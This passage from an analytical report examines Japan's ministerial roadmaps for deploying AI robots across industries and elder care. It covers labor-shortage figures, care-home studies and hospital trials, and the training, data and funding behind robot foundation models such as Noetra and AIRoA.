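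The planned 1.6 million robots may also explain why METI forecasts a small surplus of on-site transport workers in 2040. If METI's forecast already includes most of these robots, the surplus depends on their being deployed.

### Shops

In retail, robots are to start by restocking drinks and cleaning floors, and to take on checkout work only after 2030. However, the retail roadmap cites a survey in which 61.8 percent of supermarket companies were short of part-time checkout workers. Shops can move workers from the shelves to the tills, so the early robots may still ease this shortage, but only if restocking and cleaning take up enough of the staff's time.

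Drinks are a sensible place to start because bottles and cans have regular shapes, sell in large numbers and need frequent restocking. But they are slippery, and the robot has to find the right spot on an untidy shelf. When the shop changes its display, software should generate a new restocking pattern from the shelf plan. Other goods are harder because a shop sells thousands of different products and often replaces them with ones whose packaging the robot has never seen.

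Cleaning robots deal with simpler objects but more people. They must fit through narrow aisles and under shelves, detect dirt they have missed and stay out of customers' way. Shop staff must also be able to empty and repair them, because a robot may take up more time than it saves if a small store needs to call a technician whenever a brush jams.

A robot that works in one shop may fail in another with different shelves, lighting and products. The ministries want robots to work well in a new shop without new data from that shop, which engineers call zero-shot performance. The whole retail plan depends on this because a chain can spend weeks adjusting a robot for a single large warehouse, but not for each of its thousand small shops.

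The other obstacle is the high initial cost of retail robots. Current subsidies go only to small and medium-sized firms, so they exclude the large chains, which could order many identical machines and would be the natural first customers.

### Construction sites

A building site changes every day, so a corridor that is open on a robot's map may have a wall across it by the next morning. Floors have steps and gaps, communication is unreliable, and the robot may need to use a temporary elevator or pass through a door that someone has to open.

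The ministries therefore begin with building work that needs little craft skill, such as marking out. Before builders put up walls or install pipes, someone draws reference lines on the floor from the plans. A robot can draw these lines using a digital model of the building. Other robots could measure and photograph finished work, carry plasterboard or clean up. According to METI's slides from April 2026, such chores take skilled workers away from their trades.

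This division of labor seems plausible to me, and it does not require a robot that can build a wall. But building structural frames, where workers are especially hard to find, is among the long-term tasks. Until robots can do that work, they can ease the shortage there only by freeing up time for the frame builders companies still have.

Specialist building firms are often too small to afford expensive machines. The main contractor might buy a robot for them to share, because every trade on the site would benefit from its marking and carrying.

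In civil engineering, people with ordinary tools are often cheaper than robots. Sites differ so much that good results at one are weak evidence that a robot will work well at the next. Dust can block the sensors, and satellite positioning fails in tunnels and near some structures. Automating one step may also not benefit the whole project. For example, an excavator that digs twice as fast does not help if the trucks cannot remove the soil any faster.

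Public works also pose an administrative problem. Officials estimate costs, check finished work and specify how bridges are inspected using fixed standards, which need revision before contractors can easily include robots in their bids. The government has some influence here because it is a major customer for civil engineering. The land ministry plans to write the new standards alongside trials. It also plans to improve OPERA, a shared platform run by the Public Works Research Institute, so that companies do not each have to develop the same control software.

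### Security

In security, patrol robots come first, followed by machines that watch car parks and control entrances. To patrol a building, a robot has to call elevators, pass through doors, stay connected as it moves between floors, and tell whether a window is locked. Rain on a camera lens or dust in a fan can stop it. A human guard can notice a strange smell and deal with an intruder, while current robots can respond to emergencies only in limited ways.

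Most security companies are small, yet they face pressure to buy expensive Japanese-made robots because of economic-security concerns. Customers also tend to order guards and robots separately, so neither supplier can redesign the whole service. The robots are then used alongside guards and may not replace any of their work.

The industry also lacks a common measure of how much labor a robot saves. The ministries propose to record how often a person has to intervene, how many problems the robot detects and how many false alarms it raises. This would be an improvement, because the target counts each robot as one unit regardless of how much labor it saves. A patrol robot that calls for help ten times a night may need as much attention as the round it replaced.

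The roadmap's task list for security robots leaves out traffic control, in which guards stand beside roadworks and direct cars. According to METI, about 30 people a year die while doing security work, and traffic control is especially hazardous. The ministries say the later tasks are still under review. Adding traffic control would do more for safety than adding another office patrol, but the robots would have to work among fast-moving vehicles.

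### Hotels, infrastructure and heavy industry

Hotels plan to use robots by 2030 to carry supplies, look after luggage and help with security. Cleaning rooms, cooking and serving in restaurants come later. Profits are low and many hotels are small, so the cost of linking a robot to the elevator and booking system can decide whether the robot is worthwhile. Some companies are already working on the harder jobs. Kanagawa Prefecture selected a project by the robot maker Kufusha to develop a two-armed robot that would serve and clear tables and prepare drinks (*採択プロジェクトの概要*, 2025).

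The prefecture also chose a project for sewage plants by the surveying company Asia Air Survey. Robots would make the daily inspection rounds, and software would look for faults. The subsidy covers the software that stores and analyzes the data. Both projects are still in development, so they show where companies see a market but not yet whether the robots save labor.

Robots that inspect power stations and industrial plants face a similar limit. In the next few years, they can patrol, take pictures and listen for leaks. But to act on what they find, they would often have to turn a valve, press a switch or open an unfamiliar door, which the ministries class as fine hand work. An early inspection robot can therefore save a worker the walk around the plant, but may still have to call that worker when something is wrong.

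Shipyards want robots for transport, inspection, simple painting and some welding by 2030. The machines must climb steep surfaces, move through cramped spaces and avoid igniting paint vapor. In waste disposal, robots would first recognize and sort a limited range of items, partly to find lithium-ion batteries before they cause a fire. Sorting crushed and dirty waste of every kind is a later goal.

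### Farming and public services

Farming has no published robot number, though METI forecasts a large worker shortage in farming, forestry and fishing. By 2030, the ministries want robots to weed, spray, fertilize, carry produce, feed cows and clean barns. They also hope to automate the harvest of major crops by then. Pruning, sorting and harvesting a wider range of crops would come later.

Some farms are much harder for robots to work on than others. A greenhouse has level paths and predictable rows, while a hillside orchard is steep and muddy, with weak mobile coverage. A weeding robot has to tell weeds from crops. A harvesting robot has to judge ripeness and pick fruit that bruises easily without damaging the plant. A harvest may last only a few weeks, so a robot that only harvests would stand unused for most of the year. The longer-term plan for one robot that can do several farm jobs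 would reduce this idle time.

Forestry's work accident rate is about ten times the average for all industries, so safety is as strong a reason for robots as the labor shortage. The first robots would check forest roads and carry materials. Robots would fell trees later, partly because that requires them to move reliably among fallen trunks and work for long periods without a charging station or a network connection.

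The plans for disaster response have even less to do with saving labor. Fire departments want robots to enter damaged or smoke-filled buildings, look for survivors and report on conditions before people go in. Robots would also carry equipment and help investigate the causes of fires. Fighting fires and rescuing people are longer-term goals. A robot that spends most of the year in a fire station would fill almost no vacancies, but it may be worth its price if it saves one firefighter's life. The Reconstruction Agency is expanding a test site in Fukushima where developers can try robots in full-size mock-ups.

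The military's first planned tasks for robots are guarding bases, handling supplies in warehouses, moving goods short distances and gathering information after major earthquakes. The roadmap does not include using weapons. The defense ministry expects the number of service members to fall as the population shrinks, and wants to develop machines that civilian buyers can also use. Secrecy makes that harder, so officials plan to give companies simplified scenarios without classified details.

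Police would use robots for patrols, searches after disasters and decontamination after chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. They worry that someone could pass off another machine as a police robot, so they plan to teach residents what the real ones look like. To reduce costs, the ministries are also considering having public agencies share robots, which would make better use of each machine but reduce the number Japan needs to buy.

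## Robots in elder care and hospitals

Japan's ministries want 700,000 AI robots in elder care by 2040, when they expect the field to lack 570,000 workers. The elder care roadmap from the conference of ministries (ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議) contains both numbers but no calculation connecting them. To close the gap, each robot would have to do about four-fifths of one worker's job on average. The first robots will record data, carry meals and tidy rooms, which is only part of what a care worker does.

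### Where the shortfall of 570,000 comes from

The 570,000 figure is the number of extra care workers Japan would need, not a forecast of unfilled jobs. Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022, according to the health ministry's slides, *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026). Municipalities estimate how much care their residents will use, and prefectures work out how many staff this will take. Their figures add up to 2.72 million workers in 2040, and the ministry subtracts the 2022 workforce to get 570,000. The gap will be wider if the workforce shrinks and narrower if it grows. It equals 21 percent of the workers needed, close to the 25 percent that Recruit Works projects.

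Nishimura and other Keio University students point out in their policy paper *介護人材不足解消を目指して* (2025) that the number of care workers fell for the first time in fiscal 2023. By the prefectures' estimates, the workforce needed to grow by about 63,000 a year up to fiscal 2026. Japan needed 250,000 of the 570,000 extra workers by then, so almost half of the need arises before robots can do much to meet it.

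The students blame low pay more than high turnover. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, not much more than the minimum wage, according to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026).

If the 700,000 robots were spread evenly, there would be about one for every four of the 2.72 million care workers Japan needs in 2040. A nursing home with 42 care workers, the average in a 2017 survey, would have about eleven. But those 2.72 million include helpers who visit people at home. A robot in a private house serves one household and stands idle for much of the day, so it would save less labor than one in a nursing home. The ministries want robots in both settings but have not set a separate target for each.

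### Why there is no figure for 2030

The ministries do not explain why elder care has a target for 2040 but none for 2030, though the way they classify tasks suggests a reason. Every industry with a 2030 figure has at least one task for which companies have already begun to develop or introduce robots, such as moving goods in warehouses or cleaning shop floors. Elder care has none, and the ministries classify all three of its early tasks as needing technology beyond what developers will build for other industries first.

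The number of meal-carrying robots care homes could have by 2030 depends on how soon simpler carriers work well in warehouses. The same is true of robots in hotels, farming and forestry, which, like care homes, have no 2030 figure.

Elder care is the only field with a target for 2040 but no task already under way. Officials may have calculated the number of robots from the shortfall of 570,000 workers. Nobody will be able to check in 2030 whether elder care is on course to meet the target.

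### Meals and records first, lifting and bathing later

The ministries plan to start with tasks that involve little or no contact with a resident's body.

| Task | Planned for | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Recording care data | By 2030 | Records must have no errors or gaps, and the software must understand what happens in a care home |
| Serving and clearing meals | By 2030 | People and furniture in the way, changing floors, placing dishes on a resident's table |
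| Cleaning and tidying rooms | By 2030 | Doors, low beds, residents who are asleep |
| Lifting, moving and turning people | Later | Supporting a frail body safely |
| Toileting and changing diapers | Later | Dignity and hygiene |
| Bathing, grooming and dressing | Later | Working safely in heat and humidity |
| Help with eating | Later | Adjusting the help to what each person can still do |

Rehabilitation and medical procedures are also among the later tasks.

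A robot that serves meals needs some fine hand control to set the dishes down in front of the resident. Staff also bring residents to the dining room, check that the right person takes each medicine and record how much everyone has eaten. The ministries want to automate these steps too, using face recognition to check who takes each medicine. Because there is so little space under the beds, they also propose technology to move the beds.

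Developers would build a vision-language model, a type of AI that interprets images and describes them in words, to produce the records. It would need to know a lot about care, because an untouched lunch could mean that a resident feels ill, dislikes fish or is waiting for help. A record that noted only the full plate would be of little use to the next shift.

The roadmap does not list the hours staff spend on each task, so it is unclear how much time these early robots could save. The later tasks probably take more staff time. In the homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied, more than 60 percent of residents were at the two highest of five care levels, and people at the highest level cannot eat or use the toilet without help. They need this help several times a day, and it usually requires a worker's full attention. A robot that carries trays saves some walking, but a worker may still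 have to sit with a resident through the whole meal.

Lifting also does the most obvious harm to staff. About 70 percent of care workers report lower back pain, according to *Issues in applications of nursing care robots*. Eggleston and colleagues cite a ministry survey in which 14.3 percent of people who had left care jobs gave back pain as a reason. Care homes can already buy lifting machines and wearable supports. The later date applies to AI robots that could do the lifting with less human help.

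The case for starting with record-keeping software is stronger. In a draft labor-saving plan for elder care, *省力化投資促進プラン―介護―（案）* (2025), the health ministry concluded from government trials that software for records and for sharing care plans reduces clerical work, and that monitoring devices help staff time their night visits better. Neither requires a machine that moves around, so care homes could get much of this benefit without a robot.

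### Who pays for a care robot

Japan has had public long-term care insurance since 2000. The government sets the fees, and a nursing home receives the same fee for the same care whether or not it uses a robot. The home therefore cannot raise the price of insured care to cover the cost of a robot, as a factory or restaurant could try to do with its own prices.

A nursing home that buys robots cannot easily earn the money back by attracting more residents. Ordinary nursing homes are about 97 percent full on average, and Eggleston and colleagues found no significant effect of robots on revenue growth. The home must instead recover the money by cutting costs, such as overtime or recruitment. National rules require at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. Most homes employ far more than this minimum, so they have some room to reduce staff, but someone must still be there day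 and night.

Subsidies cover part of the price of a care robot. In 2017, prefectures typically paid half, up to 100,000 yen. That covered half the price of a 200,000-yen sensor but only 5 percent of the price of a 2-million-yen machine. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had such a program. The national government funded further support for care technology in its supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and its regular budget for fiscal 2025. However, according to the health ministry's draft plan, budgets and support are uneven among the prefectures, so the help a home can get depends partly on where it is.

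In April 2024, the government also added a monthly bonus to the fee system for facilities that use technology to improve productivity. It pays roughly 100 yen per resident at the basic level and 1,000 yen at the higher one, so a home with 60 residents would receive about 72,000 or 720,000 yen a year. The higher amount could help pay for sensors and software but would cover little of the price of a humanoid robot. For AI robots, the ministries now promise support over several years and a review of how fees should reward technology, including in home care.

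Private homes for older people have more freedom to invest because they can charge residents for housing and extra services. Charm Care, a listed operator of such homes, will buy 300 million yen of shares in the humanoid maker donut robotics, according to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). The two companies have been running experiments since July 2026 and plan to start with a humanoid called cinnamon. If private operators buy robots first, residents who can pay more may get them years before those in ordinary nursing homes.

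### What older robots did for staffing

The largest studies of care robots in Japan concern older devices without modern AI. Eggleston and colleagues analyzed answers from 857 nursing homes in a 2017 national survey of care providers. About 26 percent of these homes had at least one robot, compared with 17.6 percent of nursing homes in 2016. Many of the robots had neither arms nor wheels, because the official categories include monitoring systems, which alert staff when a resident falls or leaves the bed. Monitoring systems were in use at 14.9 percent of homes, lifting aids at 7.7 percent, mobility aids at 5.3 percent and communication robots at 2.8 percent.

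Nursing homes that buy robots may differ from others in ways that also affect staffing; for example, they were more likely to have a personnel manager. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures. Some prefectures planned to subsidize many robots per nursing home and others few or none, which made purchases more likely in some prefectures for reasons unrelated to how well a home was run.

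In a simple comparison, homes with robots had 3 to 8 percent more staff. The estimate based on subsidies was 28 percent more care workers, 39 percent more nurses and 26 percent more staff overall. The whole increase came from non-regular staff, many of whom work part-time or on temporary contracts. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled from an average of about 12. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to describe keeping staff as a problem, although the fall in turnover was not statistically significant.

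*Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an account of the study from Stanford University's Shorenstein APARC, seems to overstate how well this method isolates the effect of the robots. A few bed sensors seem unlikely to double a home's part-time care staff, and prefectures that planned many robots may also have helped nursing homes in other ways. The researchers tested for such differences and found little sign of them, but they could not follow the same homes over time. They also counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two half-time workers would appear to have gained staff. Vogt and Koenig note that many facilities combine robots with other remedies for the shortage.

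If the result holds, it complicates the case for the 700,000 robots, because it suggests that robots help a home attract workers and so increase its staff. The residents benefit, but the national shortage shrinks only if the new workers would not otherwise have worked in care. Some might be parents or older people who cannot manage full shifts, but others may have left another nursing home nearby.

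In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, an earlier version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka reported that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses. They considered this consistent with a lighter workload, but lower pay could also make the job less attractive.

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston followed up with data that tracked nursing homes over time. They again found that homes with robots had more staff and kept them more easily, especially non-regular care workers. As robots took over part of some tasks, workers put more effort into those that depend on human contact. Homes with robots also used fewer physical restraints, and fewer of their residents had pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying or sitting in one position for too long. Monitoring devices had the strongest link to these improvements, according to I Advance Senior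 Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee*, which also notes that the sample was small.

These are associations, and a home that improves its care may buy sensors as part of the same effort. The result is still plausible, because staff know from an alarm which resident needs them and can spend less time checking on people who are safely asleep.

### When the robot needs care

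For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), a book based on interviews and observation, the anthropologist James Wright watched care workers try out a lifting machine, the seal-shaped companion robot PARO and the small humanoid Pepper. According to Hundt's summary in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024), the robots made more work for the staff, spoiled some of the most meaningful moments of their jobs, and were eventually returned.

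Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's observation that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean, start up and put away the robots, repeatedly explain them to residents, and watch them the whole time they were in use.

Wright's account and the surveys conflict less than they seem to. A bed sensor stays in place and needs attention mainly when its alarm sounds, whereas staff have to fetch a lifting machine for each resident, and a companion robot needs someone nearby. The surveys cover hundreds of homes but contain little detail about how staff used each device, while Wright observed the daily work closely in far fewer places. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation with Wright, Danely calls the evidence on real-world use patchy.

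Managers are more positive about lifting aids than Wright's fieldwork suggests. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 nursing home managers about care robots. Between 86 and 88 percent agreed that lifting aids reduce the physical burden on staff, and 72 percent agreed that monitoring devices relieve mental stress. But managers may notice that fewer workers have sore backs and overlook the extra minutes workers spend fetching the machine.

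AI could remove some of the chores that Wright describes. A robot that drives itself to the right room and understands spoken requests would need less fetching and setting up. It would still need cleaning and repairs, and staff would have to watch it until they trusted it. The ministries seem to have learned from the earlier devices, since they want machines that care workers can easily clean and maintain themselves.

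### Trials with newer robots

The first tests of humanoids in care show that they are still far from ready. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 described a trial of the D1, a humanoid from the Japanese company Zeals, at a care facility in Tokyo. According to *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车* (2026), the robot understood spoken instructions and handed over objects. But when it tried to pour a drink from a glass jug, its arm kept shaking and it failed several times.

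The bad demonstration fits the ministries' timetable, in which robots carry things first and do fine hand work later. It also raises doubts about even the early care tasks, since a robot that serves lunch will have to handle soup and full cups. However, one demonstration does not establish how often the robot fails.

The D1 has also had a trial at Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya. A photograph with Udinmwen's article shows the wheeled robot carrying dishes on a tray there, a task close to the meal service that the ministries plan for care homes. To judge the trial, a hospital would need to know how many trays the robot delivers in an hour, how often someone has to step in and whether it saves staff time.

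For three days in March 2026, Zeals had tested a different robot, the two-legged Chinese humanoid Unitree G1, at the University of Tsukuba Hospital. ZEALS (2026) called the test a success, with tasks that included walking autonomously, avoiding obstacles, guiding people by voice and making deliveries. A test of this length can show whether a robot is able to do these tasks, but it is too short to show whether the robot would reduce nurses' workload over a year.

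Some hospitals already use simpler machines routinely. Toyota Memorial Hospital introduced 24 transport robots in connection with a new ward that opened in May 2023, according to Toyota's *Bring Potaro to Medical Sites as Soon as Possible!*. Keio University Hospital has used FORRO, a delivery robot made by Kawasaki Heavy Industries, since April 2025, according to Keio University's *Launch of a Partner Robot to Work Alongside Healthcare Professionals* (2025). In *知多半島総合医療センターは医療 DX を強力に推進* (2026), 知多半島総合医療機構, a hospital group in Aichi Prefecture, reports good results with self-driving carriers.

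Laboratory work may be the next step. In August 2025, Fujita Health University and Kawasaki Heavy Industries (2025) reported a trial in which FORRO delivered patients' samples and a second robot, Nyokkey, used its arms to load them into the testing machine. They called the combination a world first. Sample tubes are much easier for robots to handle than meals or people because they have standard shapes and always go to the same place.

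This experience should help with the roadmap for medical care, for which the ministries have not published a number of robots or a list of tasks. Deliveries would be an obvious place to start. But hospitals face the same financial problem as nursing homes, because the government also sets the fees for insured treatment.

### Dignity, privacy and safety

The main ethical objection to care robots is that human company is part of care. A worker who brings lunch can ask how a resident slept and notice that she looks pale. If a robot brings the tray, a lonely person may lose one of the few conversations of the day. Wright found that staff lose something too, because such moments are often what they value most in the job.

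Supporters of robots reply that machines can give staff more time for residents. The follow-up study by Lee and colleagues supports this, since workers in homes with robots put more effort into tasks that need a human touch. But the effect on residents depends on how managers use the time saved. A short-staffed home may use it to run shifts with fewer workers, which would leave residents with less human contact.

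Toileting and bathing raise the question of dignity most directly, because being handled by a machine could feel degrading. The ministries list dignity as a requirement for any robot that helps with the toilet. Some people, though, might prefer a machine to a stranger or to a long wait for a busy worker. When the government made an earlier robot plan in 2015, about 60 percent of people said they would want robots to be used in care, but the question was too general to show much about whether they would accept one in the bathroom.

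Privacy becomes harder to protect as robots' vision improves. The planned machines would recognize faces, record what residents eat and detect whether they are asleep. The ministries want to process sensitive data inside the care home and are considering guidelines on personal information. Local processing reduces the risk of leaks, but robots would still observe residents in their bedrooms, and people with dementia may not be able to give meaningful consent. A worker who opens the door several times a night to check on someone also intrudes on their privacy. A simple bed sensor may be less intrusive than either the worker or a camera.

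Robots can also cause injuries. In a research brief, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston reported more falls in homes that used mobility robots, which help residents move around. They suggest that frail people can get hurt when they use new technology to become more active. Some residents might accept that risk to walk to the toilet on their own.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for an accident involving an AI robot. If a robot knocks a resident over, the manufacturer, the software developer, the care home or the worker on duty could be at fault. The ministries acknowledge that safety standards for AI robots are not yet properly classified, and they plan to clarify liability and risk assessment for care homes. Those rules matter most for the later tasks, in which a robot could drop a resident and break her hip.

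## The AI meant to run the robots and what robots can do now

A conventional factory arm replays the movements an engineer has taught it. It could pour drinks all day without spilling if every jug and glass stood in exactly the same place, but if someone moved the jug by ten centimeters, the arm would pour onto the table.

The AI robots in Japan's plan are supposed to cope when an object, such as a jug, has been moved. A robot foundation model would control them. This is a large AI model that developers train on data from many robots and tasks, then adapt to a particular machine. In its strategy, the government's interministerial conference on AI robotics (ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議) expects such models to adapt to new products and layouts using new data, with much less reprogramming and custom equipment.

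The ministries say in the roadmaps that programmed robots still offer good precision, speed and cost on simple, fixed jobs. AI robots so far do only simple work, and their speed and precision are still a problem.

### How a robot would stock a shelf

Suppose a worker tells a wheeled robot with one arm to put the green tea on the second shelf. The robot would probably use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and words and produces movements. The ministries consider this family of models the leading approach for now. The process would run roughly like this:

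1. Cameras on the robot's head and wrist photograph the crate and the shelf, while sensors in the joints measure the position of the arm. Software converts the images, the readings and the worker's words into lists of numbers.
2. The vision-language part of the model links "green tea" to certain bottles in the picture and "second shelf" to the gap where they belong. Developers usually start from a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it may recognize a brand that never appeared in the robot's own training data.
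3. The action part predicts the next second or so of movement, as a series of target positions for the joints and the gripper.
4. A conventional controller turns those targets into electric currents for the motors, often hundreds of times a second. A separate safety system can stop the arm if it hits something.
5. The cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats. If the bottle has slipped, the next prediction starts from where the bottle is now.

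Working a whole shift also requires planning. The robot has to find out which drinks are missing, fetch the right crate and decide the order of its tasks. Some developers use a second, slower model to plan the job and break it into short instructions for the VLA.

Google DeepMind showed in 2023 how much internet data can help. Its RT-2 model produced movements as strings of numbers, the way a language model produces words. RT-2 succeeded in 62 percent of attempts with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, compared with 32 percent for the earlier RT-1. The robot could pick up an object it had never handled, but the internet data gave it no new physical skills, so it could use only the kinds of movement in its robot data.

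The ministries list five of their nine shared technical problems for drinks restocking: object recognition, movement without manual teaching, stable driving, secure gripping, and data and maintenance. A better AI model would mainly help with the first two and would do little for a gripper that cannot hold a wet can.

### Demonstrations, trial and error, and simulation

Developers train most of these models by imitation learning. A person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the sensor readings and the person's movements. Developers then adjust the model until the movements it predicts closely match the recorded ones.

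This method's weakness is that skilled operators make few serious mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. A small error can leave the gripper in a position the training data does not cover, which makes another error more likely. In the worst case, the number of errors grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task quadruples the errors.

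In reinforcement learning, the robot improves by trial and error. Developers define a reward, such as one point for every bottle left standing on the shelf, and software adjusts the model toward movements that earn more points. This way, a robot can become faster than its human teacher and learn to correct its own mistakes. But it needs many attempts, and a real robot practicing with glass bottles would break a lot of them.

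In simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practice at once without breaking real glass. But a simulated bottle may be slightly less slippery than a real one, or a simulated bag may crumple in the wrong way, so a robot that performs well on the computer can fail in the shop. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. They can reduce it by randomly varying friction, weight and lighting during training, so that the model doesn't depend on one exact setting. The ministries also plan physical copies of workplaces where developers can adjust a model before they install it.

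Simulation has helped robots more with walking than with fine hand work. Computers can calculate quite well how a hard foot meets a floor, but calculating how ten fingers fold a shirt is much harder.

Real data is therefore valuable and scarce. In a 2025 essay in *Science Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg described a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発* describes a Japanese humanoid project that aims for 150,000 hours of data by September 2029, or about 17 years' worth. The difference in scale is enormous, although hours of reading and hours of robot work are not really comparable.

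### How the data loop is supposed to work

The ministries admit that Japan has fallen behind in training ever larger models on text from the web. They hope to do better with data from factories, warehouses and care homes, which competitors cannot simply download. They plan to use data from working robots to improve each new version of the AI.

If 50 restocking robots keep knocking over a new bottle with a narrow base, their cameras, force sensors and logs record each failure. Engineers then clean the data by matching the timing of the video to the arm's movements, labeling the failed attempts and removing customers' faces. They also settle who may use the recordings, add corrected demonstrations and retrain the model.

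The new version then has to pass tests, first in simulation and then on a copy of the shelf. The engineers need to test it on older products too, because retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well. They also have to test the whole robot, since a good model can still fail with a worn gripper. If the tests go well, all 50 robots receive the update, and a shop that has never sold the bottle can get it too.

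The AI Robot Association (AIRoA) is preparing a small version of this loop in people's homes. According to a project summary from NEDO, the state research agency, the association will collect data from robots in at least 35 households. People will control many movements remotely at first, and the robots will do more on their own as the model improves. AIRoA could then add households without adding as many remote operators.

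### Where the loop could break

The loop cannot start without robots, and companies won't buy many until they work well. The ministries describe a similar deadlock in manufacturing, where makers won't invest in mass production without demand and buyers stay away because low production keeps prices high. Publicly funding robots that mainly collect data is one way to break the deadlock.

Robots produce data quickly once they are at work. The humanoid project plans to have 200 robots when it reaches 150,000 hours of recordings. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would record that much in 19 days, and the 347,000 robots foreseen in the roadmaps by 2030 would record almost 2.8 million hours a day. But most of this data would be repetitive, and the ten-thousandth recording of the same cart in the same corridor does little to improve a model, so the variety of the data matters more than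 the number of hours.

Incompatible data is a harder problem. Companies record images, forces and maintenance logs in different formats and levels of detail, and much of this data can't be used for training in its original form. Even perfectly labeled recordings from one robot may not work for another. Joint angles from an arm with six joints do not directly fit an arm with seven, and a suction cup picks up a box differently from a hand. According to the shipbuilding roadmap, the industry has no common data sets or test environments, and without them each shipyard would have to collect its own examples of welding.

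Companies may also refuse to share their data, because a recording of a production line can reveal the techniques that make a factory better than its rivals. The ministries offer closed networks, access controls and "data spaces", which let companies keep their data in their own systems and decide who may use it. This reduces the risk of leaks, but a manufacturer may still object to training a model that its competitors can use. The best solution would be to give contributors something in return, such as a better model or lower fees, because otherwise each company has a reason to wait for others to contribute first.

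### Noetra and the trillion yen

SoftBank and other firms founded Noetra to build the large Japanese model behind the strategy. This multimodal foundation model will handle text, images, video and sound at first, and information about physical space later. Other developers would use it as the basis for smaller models that control robots, factories or cars. They could also use it to generate artificial training data.

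Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are Noetra's core members. *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, a joint announcement published by Honda, puts the total number of investors at 44. The investors include the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, so some firms that would use the model also have a stake in its developer. Much of the research team is on loan from the core members and from organizations such as AIST, a public research institute. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company that has also invested, brings experience in controlling real machines (Preferred Networks, 2026).

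On 30 June, METI announced that it had selected Noetra and AIST to lead the project, also known as FRONTia. Noetra will develop the models, and AIST will study new methods with institutions in the United States, Canada, France and Britain. According to METI, industry minister Akazawa told reporters that Japan's advantage lies in data from fields such as elder care, disaster response and the cleanup of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

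The budget for fiscal 2026 is 387.3 billion yen, according to METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), though another slide in the document has 378,299 million yen. The second figure is probably a misprint for 387,299 million, which rounds to the 387.3 billion yen of aid reported in Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*.

The official documents are less clear about the 1 trillion yen over five years. That total appears in Jiji Press' *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* and in *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the market research firm IDC. NEDO's basic plan, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, confirms the five-year period but gives no total budget. Outside experts will review the models every year and judge whether the project should continue. METI also plans quarterly checks and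 ties each new budget to the reviews, so it is safer to treat the trillion yen as a ceiling.

Noetra began full-scale research on 16 July. The next day, companies that prepare industrial data for AI met to discuss working with the project, as GENIAC (2026) reported. Noetra's first models, for reasoning and Japanese language, are due in stages from fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. METI's modest initial aim is to match the performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use. As of April, officials had not chosen the tests to measure this.

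Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, has called the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*). Yet the project relies heavily on an American supplier, Nvidia. Noetra plans a computing center with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and construction is due to start in April 2027. IDC calls this a sovereignty "built on dependence". A Japanese model would protect companies if a foreign developer changed its terms or withdrew its model, but not if the supply of chips were cut off.

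The trained models will be available to developers in Japan while the project is running, according to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. METI wants at least 80 percent of companies that deploy physical AI to use them by fiscal 2030, but it will count only companies that receive a certain amount of state support. These companies may choose the Japanese models to please their funder, so reaching the target would be weak evidence that the models are better than foreign ones.

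### AIRoA and GENIAC

AIRoA is working more directly on robot control. NEDO has hired the association to build data sets and robot foundation models from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2029. AIRoA is due to release an open-source beta version of its robot model around June 2027, so companies should be able to try it and adapt it to their own machines.

This beta version will come out well before Noetra has a model that handles video and sound, so AIRoA will probably have to start from another model. The ministries promise a robot model based on the Japanese model "as early as possible". AIRoA also intends to join Nvidia's coalition for open physical AI models, along with Fanuc, Yaskawa, Sony and SoftBank, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026). Several of Noetra's backers are therefore keeping the option of using foreign models, which seems sensible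 given how uncertain the Japanese project is.

GENIAC is a support program that METI and NEDO have run since February 2024. It first helped developers of AI models get computing power, and now also subsidizes the development and purchase of robots for collecting data. In May 2026 the organizers chose nine projects that prepare manufacturing and other data for AI and two that develop robot foundation models, according to METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026). The humanoid project with the 150,000-hour goal is also part of GENIAC.

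| Planned date | What is due |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | Beta version of AIRoA's robot foundation model |
| August 2027 | First version of the GENIAC humanoid's VLA |
| June 2028 | Start of operations at Noetra's computing center |
| March 2029 | Noetra model for text, images, video and sound |
| September 2029 | Finished VLA for the GENIAC humanoid |
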